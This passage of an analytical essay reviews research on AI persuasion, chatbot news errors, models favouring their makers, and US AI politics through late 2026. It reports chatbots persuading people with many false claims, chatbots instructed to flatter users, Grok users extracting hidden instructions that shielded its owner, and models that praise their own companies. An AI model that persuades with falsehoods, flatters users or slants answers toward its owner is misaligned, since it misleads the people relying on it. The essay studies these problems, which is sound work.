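In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by over 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that led to the most action.

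The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People whose partner told them more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to feel lied to (the correlation was 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. This is the most worrying result for public understanding, because people who believe they have just learned a lot have little reason to ask more questions. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for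 AI's overall advantage, though, because the experimenters randomly varied the speed and length of the AI's replies but not their accuracy.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. A friend, a doctor or a trusted local politician might do much better than a debating champion, and any of them might do better face to face.

### How long persuasion lasts and whom it reaches

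*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect remained a month after people talked to an AI model. Much less survives after longer gaps. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 of their participants, most about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months.

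An effect of 1.9 points ten months after a single chat is still surprisingly durable. But a campaign trying to win an election this way would have to reach people close to the vote or keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, which is a very important question for chatbots that people use every day.

Outside an experiment, a chatbot can only persuade people who choose to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 10,465 people in total, in which chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. The researchers then advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who would talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1 per cent) wrote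 at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. They assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that advertisements would work only 1 per cent as well, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. At the median estimate of 14 per cent, persuading a voter with advertisements would cost about $7, much less than with a chatbot.

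The chatbots in those experiments were also older models, and their instructions emphasised building rapport, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to supply information. Both studies could therefore be right about the systems they tested.

Political campaigns have found other ways to start conversations with voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to exchange text messages with them. More importantly, reaching people may be the hard part of persuasion, and the companies that run popular chatbots already do it without needing to advertise. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures that Zu quotes.

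*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint by political scientists, argues that fears about AI persuasion are probably exaggerated. It predicts that most people will still consume very little political news and that public opinion will remain hard to change in a lasting way. Its larger concern is that governments that control AI development could build their preferred version of events into the technology. They would not need to persuade a chatbot's users, who might never learn that this version was disputed.

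### Errors in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a large test of AI assistants by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, working with the BBC. In 18 countries and 14 languages, 22 broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news. The test had 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, and journalists reviewed every answer for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

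The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers about the news, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The assistants had improved somewhat since the BBC's own test, published in February 2025.

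The 45 per cent figure overstates how often the assistants misled people about events, because it includes answers that were true but badly sourced. Bad sourcing still makes it harder for people to question a claim, since they need to know where it came from to check it or complain about it. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists other faults, including an over-confident tone, invented links and refusals to answer legitimate questions about the news.

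The test has two other weaknesses. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in finding faults, although those faults can still be real. The journalists also did not grade a comparison group of people who had looked up the same stories with a search engine or read only a headline. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would help because companies have since replaced the models it tested.

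### Learning from a chatbot and from a search engine

Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in Britain how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the topics, using either a chatbot or an internet search engine, and answered again. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by about the same amount. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, two minutes sooner than the search users.

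Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search worked equally well. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.05 on their scale would be negligible, but the plausible range ran from 0.09 in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots. The overall effect of doing research was about 0.26, so chatbot users might have learned anywhere from a third less to half more than people who used search.

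Results from the United States are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, use Google or get no help in two nationally representative experiments, one about crime rates and one about vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help but, on most measures, not substantially more than those who used Google.

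In a further experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people learned just as much when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them or to flatter their existing views. This probably doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' results. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so its users' views may have shifted in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. The participants were also researching facts, and it is harder to talk people out of a fact they are looking up than to change their opinion of a policy they have rarely thought about.

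In all these trials, the experimenters chose the topics, so participants didn't have to realise that there was something to look up. That limit matters more here than any of the trials' figures. A similar trial in Australia in 2016 could have tested whether a chatbot explained income averaging correctly, but not whether someone with a debt notice would have thought to ask if averaging was lawful.

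### Fewer visits to the people who report the news

Chatbots and search engines can find only what somebody has already written down. If no reporter goes to a council meeting, an AI summary of the local news will leave the meeting out, and readers are unlikely to notice. AI could therefore damage public understanding even if its answers were accurate, by drawing readers away from the news outlets they pay for.

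Google now puts AI summaries above many of its search results. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches that produced a summary and 15 per cent of those that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1 per cent of the searches that produced one. The gap in clicks on ordinary results may be partly because Google tends to show summaries for simple questions, where people would have clicked on fewer results anyway.

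About 18 per cent of the searches produced a summary. If the summaries caused the entire gap, a newspaper that got 40 per cent of its visits from search would have lost about 3 per cent of its visits at that rate. If every search had produced a summary, it would have lost about 19 per cent. A newspaper with thin profits could survive the smaller loss much more easily.

A newspaper that loses visits to AI summaries does not necessarily publish fewer stories, and the effect on its reporting is much harder to measure than the lost traffic. Newspapers were losing money and staff long before AI summaries, and nobody can count the investigations an editor never assigned. A convincing study would have to compare similar newspapers that lost different amounts of traffic to AI, and track how many reporters each employed and how many public meetings those reporters attended.

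Some publishers are getting money back from AI companies. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, reports that OpenAI pays People Inc. at least $16 million a year and that Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* about $20 million. Both publishers are large and have valuable archives, while a small local paper has much less to sell. These payments also make newspapers depend on companies they ought to investigate. Most of the agreements are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much a newspaper would lose if it upset the AI company paying it.

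### Answers that favour the owner

The clearest cases of tampering with a chatbot's political answers involve Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions and found one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the company began publishing its instructions for the chatbot.

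Both changes were crude enough for users to catch within days. If a company trained a preference into the model instead of writing it into the instructions, there would be no written instruction for users to find. Grok's users could also compare its answers with those of other chatbots, but this would help less if several companies wanted to hide the same thing.

Models can also favour their makers without being told to. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave four widely used models word-association tasks. The models overwhelmingly paired good qualities with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the interface meant for programmers, where the models often did not identify themselves correctly. When the researchers convinced a model that it was a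 competitor's product, it favoured the competitor.

Auditors often test models through that interface, so they could find no bias in a chatbot that favours its owner whenever the public uses it. However, pairing "Google" with a pleasant word is very different from giving bad advice about Google. The preference did appear in more realistic tasks, such as judging job candidates, but there is little evidence on whether chatbots slant their answers about AI regulation.

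Researchers could get better evidence by asking matched questions. Suppose they collected 100 known scandals at each of two AI companies and asked both companies' chatbots about all 200. If each chatbot left out the serious facts in 30 per cent of cases about its owner and 10 per cent of cases about its rival, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test would miss scandals that no one had uncovered. It would also miss any bias towards the AI industry that both chatbots shared, but researchers could check for this by adding scandals at drug companies and banks.

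Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developers of persuasive AI can gain influence even if everyone has equal access to it, because the developers decide which positions it will argue for. For example, a union and an employer could both pay for the same system and find that it argued the employer's case slightly better, and only the company that built it could know why.

### Correcting beliefs and easing disagreement

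AI can also persuade people to give up mistaken beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss the evidence for it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues (2025) reduced belief even when they presented the AI as a human expert, so the effect does not seem to depend on people seeing machines as impartial.

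But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The same technique can serve either purpose, depending on who writes the instructions. Talking people out of suspicions could also protect those in power. In 2017, the claim that Australian officials were hiding legal advice about Robodebt would have sounded like a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot relying on the Ombudsman's published report might have talked someone out of believing it.

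AI can also help people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each gave it their opinion on a political question. It drafted a statement the group might accept, they criticised the draft, and it revised the statement. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together. The study involved 5,734 people, some of them in a virtual citizens' assembly.

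Such a system could help a divided public find a demand that most of its members would support, which would raise p in the condition p × L > C. It could also weaken the demand, because a statement everyone can accept may leave out the point on which an angry minority is right. Whoever runs the system decides how much weight to give dissent.

Other tools work on one person or one conversation at a time:

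- *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) tested an assistant that suggested more considerate wording before people sent a message to an opponent. They could ignore the suggestion. The conversations improved, and people became more committed to treating opponents fairly in a democracy.
- For *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot, which discussed either how Republicans think about environmental policy or cats and dogs. Those who discussed Republicans felt warmer towards them, but most of the effect had gone a week later.
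- In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with AI made people score higher on intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. Among 400 participants, this moderate effect had not faded after 14 days.

Of these results, the last comes closest to testing whether people ask better questions, because people who think they may be wrong have a reason to look further. But a humility score doesn't measure whether they do. Small changes to a tool may also matter a lot. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that people's attitudes towards opponents softened immediately when they argued for their own side with an AI. Having to argue for the other side may have produced slower but longer-lasting gains, though that evidence is exploratory.

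People's own reports of what they learned are unreliable. Users of a voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) mostly agreed they understood politics better afterwards, and daily chatbot users were more than twice as likely as people who rarely used one to report a higher level of learning. They may have learned more, or they may just have liked the product. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants also felt they had learned from false claims.

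### Knowing less, or relying on someone else

These trials have so far found little sign that chatbots leave people worse informed than search engines do. The evidence is clearer that some people are changing the sources they rely on. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, as cited by beSpacific, found that 7 per cent of online news consumers used AI assistants for news, rising to 15 per cent among those under 25.

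A general decline in public understanding would do different damage from a shift towards relying on AI companies for information. In a general decline, people would know less and ask less, whichever source they used. After a shift, they might seem better informed, but the reliability of what they knew would depend on the company supplying it. Ordinary knowledge tests could easily miss this dependence, because people would do well on them as long as the company had no reason to hide anything.

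A longer experiment could distinguish between the two. Researchers would give some people a chatbot for six months and give a control group only newspapers and a search engine. Everyone would then read official documents with a suspicious gap, such as a benefits scheme that never mentions its legal basis, and the researchers would count how many people asked about it. During this test, some chatbot users would have their usual chatbot, some would have none, and some would have one that the researchers had secretly instructed to avoid the subject. The researchers would tell everyone the truth afterwards.

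| What six months of use had done | Usual chatbot | No chatbot | Chatbot that avoids the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General decline | Fewer people ask than in the control group | Fewer | Fewer |
| Shift in reliance | As many or more | Fewer | Far fewer |
| Better understanding | More | As many or more | Many still ask |

The researchers would also need to know how good ordinary chatbots were at the time. The method in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) could help. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. Tests with definite answers are easier to repeat every few months than the EBU's reviews by journalists, though they reveal less about context or fairness.

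Most people have always depended on newspapers, unions or better-informed friends to tell them when something was wrong, and this is not a failure in itself. But a shift from a hundred newspapers to three chatbots would be worrying even if the chatbots made fewer mistakes, because one company's decision could keep a subject from a third of the public.

Hadshar described to Qureshi how this might look in a country that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties use biased AI systems, run by big technology companies, to help pick the candidates. The candidates they pick approve of what those companies are doing, and voters choose whoever offers them the best payments from the state. A voter there could know all the facts about the candidates, but she would have to wonder who was missing from the ballot to question the arrangement.

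## When governments respond to the public

Politicians are less likely to ignore a voter who knows what an AI company has done if many other people know too, and if the politicians need a lot from those people. Researchers tested both ideas in studies of newspapers, leaflets and oil long before anyone applied them to AI. None studied a government that could replace its workers with AI, but their results give some idea of how strong each effect might be.

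### Newspapers and leaflets

Indian state governments hand out cheap food and disaster relief when harvests fail, but some respond much more than others. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared 16 states from 1958 to 1992 and found that those with higher newspaper circulation responded more. In a state with median circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution. Where circulation was higher than in three-quarters of the states, the rise was about 2.3 per cent. Newspapers in local languages accounted for most of the effect, probably because they covered local disasters.

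States with many newspaper readers also tend to have better-educated and better-organised voters, who might have got relief anyway. Besley and Burgess partly addressed this by comparing each state with itself over time, but a state can gain both readers and well-organised voters in the same decade, which makes their effects hard to separate.

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), by James Snyder and David Strömberg, compares American congressional districts by how closely they match the areas where newspapers sell. District boundaries often cut across those areas. Editors have good reason to write about a representative when nearly all their readers live in that representative's district, but much less when their readers are spread across six districts. People in districts that matched newspaper markets poorly read less about their representatives and knew less about them.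 Those representatives spoke at fewer congressional hearings, voted with their party more often, and brought home less federal money.

Politicians don't draw district boundaries at random, but they rarely draw them to suit a newspaper. The more serious objection is that money spent in one district comes partly from taxpayers in all the others. Press coverage seems to make a representative work harder for her own voters, but that may not make Congress govern any better.

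Giving people information directly has been less successful. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019) combines the results of seven randomised trials in six countries, which Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated for the first round of the Metaketa project. Shortly before an election, researchers gave some voters facts about how their politicians had performed, such as the findings of an audit of municipal spending. On average this had almost no effect on how people voted, whether the news was better or worse than they expected. The teams agreed how to analyse the data before seeing it, so they could not pick out only the trials that worked.

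The Metaketa trials tested a fairly weak intervention, however. A leaflet or text message reaches one person, once, a few weeks before the vote, and she doesn't know who else received it. A newspaper reaches a whole town for years, and each reader knows that the neighbours have probably seen the same story. Politicians know this too and can change course long before an election. The trials could not detect that kind of response, because they mostly measured what voters did.

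A chatbot that explains a council's budget to one resident works more like the leaflet than the newspaper. A thousand residents could each learn about the same waste and each assume that nobody else had noticed. AI could then make people much better informed without greatly raising p, the chance that they notice *and* coordinate. Nobody has tested this, but a town where residents had good chatbots and no newspaper would be a good place to try.

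### Oil, democracy and the press

Drago and Laine's comparison between AI and oil depends on oil income making governments less responsive. The best-known evidence is the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. He found some support for several explanations: oil-rich governments could tax their people lightly, spend more on their security forces, and get rich without the factories and schools that tend to produce organised workers.

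But Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait differ from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that Ross's method confused the effect of oil with these older differences. They followed each country over a much longer period, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that countries became less democratic over the long run as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If anything, resource income went with slightly more democracy.

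Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil seemed to keep dictators in power only after governments took over the oilfields in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies owned most of the oil in poor countries and kept much of the profit. A study that averages over two centuries would therefore hide the effect by including decades in which rulers had little oil money to spend. This is a good answer, but it also means the evidence for the curse comes from a few decades, during which many other things were happening.

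*Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, bears on secrecy because it models why some dictators tolerate a fairly free press. Such a press exposes lazy or corrupt officials whom a dictator would have trouble identifying himself, but it also informs the public, which might help people organise a revolt. In the model, a dictator without oil accepts that risk because he needs a competent administration to make the economy grow, while a dictator with oil can tolerate bad officials and silences the press. Consistent with the model, countries with more oil had less press freedom than their other characteristics would predict, and the effect was strongest where democracy was weakest.

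The study's main weakness is its measurements. Press freedom scores are the judgements of experts, who may mark down a country they already think of as a typical oil dictatorship. Known oil reserves also depend on how much exploration has been done, which a government's politics can affect. Following the same countries over time helps, but press freedom changes slowly and the study covers a fairly short period.

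### How far AI income would resemble oil income

Most of this evidence is about why dictatorships last. There is much less evidence on whether a new source of income can turn an established democracy into a dictatorship, which is what people in America or Europe would want to know. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, and the press study found little effect in strong democracies. Venezuela is a worrying case because it held competitive elections for decades before its government became authoritarian. But it already had oil when those elections began, so oil alone cannot explain both the decades of elections and the later turn to authoritarian rule.

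If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became harmful once rulers controlled the money from it. AI income still goes mostly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. That would change if a government nationalised its AI companies or merged their projects, as some people propose for safety reasons. AI companies also sell a lot to customers at home, while an oil state can sell nearly everything abroad. This gives AI companies some interest in people at home being able to pay, though their customers might increasingly be other companies.

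AI could be worse than oil in one respect. The dictator in Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model tolerates journalists because he needs them to monitor his officials. If an AI system could monitor the officials for him, or replace them, he would lose that reason even in a country with no oil.

The oil studies therefore give moderate support to the claim that governments with independent income listen less to the public, mainly where they already listened little. They are weak evidence about the American government in 2026, which still gets most of its revenue from people who work. Comparing what Americans asked for with what they got provides better evidence about that government.

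### What Americans told pollsters

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted their government to restrain AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents to a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. More than half of voters thought neither President Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

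Politicians had had at least a year to notice public support for stronger AI rules. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported that two-thirds of those surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured pausing work on systems that could outperform people at most tasks until there were stronger rules. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 77 per cent of those polled in May called federal regulation extremely or very urgent.

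The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from early 2026, while their general views of AI hardly changed. Quinnipiac University's autumn poll put opposition higher, at nearly three-quarters of voters. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats in that poll were opposed.

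A poll differs from a considered demand because respondents spend only a few seconds on each question and don't have to give anything up. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In December 2025, Navigator Research tested two replies to an argument that data centres bring economic development. People preferred the reply about building them responsibly by 44 points, but the one about slowing or stopping them by only 4.

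People also want things from AI policy that are hard for a government to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down and also to develop it faster than China. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, but half thought it was good for them personally. Voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* were almost evenly divided over whether the industry, the states or Congress should regulate it. A month later, in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63 per cent had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

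Although the polls are poor evidence of which rules Americans wanted, they are good evidence that most wanted binding rules of some kind. Pollsters with different politics, asking different questions, keep finding majorities in both parties for more regulation. Some of the questions mentioned a drawback. In a Quinnipiac survey cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

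### What Washington did

By October 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general limits on advanced AI. The president preferred voluntary arrangements, and in June he signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their models for a security review. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram notes that a poll taken just afterwards found that 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats favoured a formal review process.

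On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' promises included working with independent auditors. CNA reports that the agreement states no consequences for a company that breaks it. In Bovens's terms, the auditors might ask questions and pass judgement, but the companies' obligation to explain themselves would last only as long as they wished.

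The government did have a stronger tool in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC had opened an inquiry into the AI industry weeks before the Accord. The public learned of it only the morning after the signing, when the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had attended the ceremony, confirmed it. Days later, Trump appointed him to a task force that manages relations with the companies he was investigating.

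Austin argues that this sequence shows a few officials and executives making the decisions in private. The administration could approve cooperation it liked and threaten legal action against cooperation it disliked, including attempts to slow down. Trump had publicly warned the companies of criminal and regulatory action if they tried. The argument is strong on the conflict of interest but weaker on the delay, because investigators often keep an inquiry quiet at first so that nobody destroys evidence, and a few weeks is not long. An inquiry that ended without a published finding would be more troubling.

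The federal government also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump pursued much the same aim without the Senate. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

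This is the best evidence for the view that concentrated interests blocked what the public wanted. It isn't conclusive, because many voters share Trump's usual reason, that America must stay ahead of China. But a president who merely weighed safety against competition differently from the public would not need to stop states from making their own choice.

### What states and cities did

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 after heavy opposition from the industry, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before signing it in December. Illinois followed with SB 315.

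The veto and the changes support the view that the industry blocks public demands. But three large states now have laws where none did two years earlier, and the latest also requires audits, which supports the view that democracy works, but slowly. A law that passes only after the industry has weakened it is still a response to the public, but a smaller one than the public asked for.

Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group asked him to veto it. Colorado, by contrast, rewrote its 2024 AI Act after xAI and the US Justice Department sued. The replacement, signed in May 2026, relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group's complaint that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on either suit,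 so the threat of losing was apparently enough to make Colorado change its law.

In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, though he plans to reintroduce it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his objection to a three-year federal ban on new state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The industry replies that companies, especially small ones, would struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a reasonable argument for one national law, but not for having neither a national law nor state ones.

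Governments responded to the public most quickly on data centres. New York and Texas both paused permits for large ones in 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The Texas pause is more surprising because the state had a Republican governor and was one of the main places where companies were building data centres.

The condition p × L > C helps explain why. Residents can see and hear a data centre, and they all get electricity bills, so p is high. The company needs a permit from officials those residents elect, which gives them a simple way to impose a penalty. Refusing the permit loses the area some tax revenue and jobs, but C is small compared with what a president would risk by restraining an industry that supports much of the stock market. An unreleased model is much harder to see, and no town council can block it. If this explanation is right, the public will keep winning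 disputes over data centres sooner than disputes over the AI systems that run in them.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry also tried to influence who would write the laws. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed its main political fund, Leading the Future, which wanted light federal regulation. The fund's main opponent, Public First, wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million.

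Public First got some of its money from Anthropic, so voters were often choosing between candidates supported by different parts of the AI industry. A company may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to cope with them better than its competitors would. Whatever its motives, ordinary voters did not decide which safety policies the money would promote.

The most famous contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who had written the RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can hardly explain his defeat. Many people still took it as proof that the industry could punish a legislator for regulating it.

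The race may still have frightened other legislators. A state senator considering an AI law would notice the $8 million more than the $15 million, because she could expect to make enemies but couldn't count on a rich defender. But the victory also lost the winners some support. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The fund's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it in October. By then, the AI funds were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

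In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These figures are very weak evidence of whether the spending worked, because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won anyway. It presumably hoped to have access to them after the election.

The industry did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the spending of AI and cryptocurrency funds. The day after the election, the side these funds backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner. The funds had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was not AI money, however. The crypto fund Fairshake alone spent $166 million in the campaign, including $64 million trying to defeat Ohio Democrat Sherrod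 Brown, who won.

### What the voters meant

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the victory to anger over data centres. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

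That does not mean AI changed 56 per cent of votes, or even 5 per cent, because many of these people would have voted the same way anyway. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Associated Press poll a month earlier had found that few people trusted either party more on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes some Democratic winners who campaigned hard on the issue, but Democrats who hardly mentioned it won too.

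A better test would compare similar districts with and without a proposed data centre. If the swing to the Democrats was four points larger in the districts with a proposal, it would be reasonable to attribute much of that difference to data centres. If the swing was the same everywhere, the national mood would be the more likely cause.

Local ballots are much clearer evidence of a considered public demand than telephone polls. On the same day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Voters were answering one question, with legal effect, about a place they knew, and they had usually heard arguments from both sides. However, cities where people were already angry were more likely to hold a vote.

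### What followed the election

The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill on advanced AI, changed soon afterwards. The June draft from its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would have stopped states from making certain AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. California could keep a stricter rule, while a state with no rule would get the federal minimum.

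The timing suggests that the election caused the change. Trahan no longer needed as many Republican votes in the House, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the new version. That version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new ones. The episode is a fairly clear case of voters changing what a legislator proposed, even if most of them were voting about something else.

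Getting the bill passed is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A law's supporters must succeed at every one of these stages, so an industry can stop it by persuading enough people at just one. Allies in safe seats may therefore help Leading the Future more than its record in close races suggests.

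Other obstacles have nothing to do with AI money, so attributing every delay to the industry overestimates its power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own responsibilities.

Some Republicans are willing to act. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group to work on AI safety laws. The states may move faster, since Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

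### Blocked or only slow

Public support for a policy does not predict very well whether it becomes law. The table compares four policies, using surveys from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* (as cited by Austin) and Quinnipiac (as reported by WSHU).

| Policy | Support | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making companies publish safety test results | 89% | Some disclosure under state laws; no federal requirement |
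| Letting the federal government block a risky system | 80% | In the FRONTIER Act, which has not passed |
| Pausing AI development and data-centre construction until there are safeguards | 63% | No national pause |
| Keeping data centres out of one's own community | Nearly 75% | Restrictions in 43 cities; permits paused in two states |

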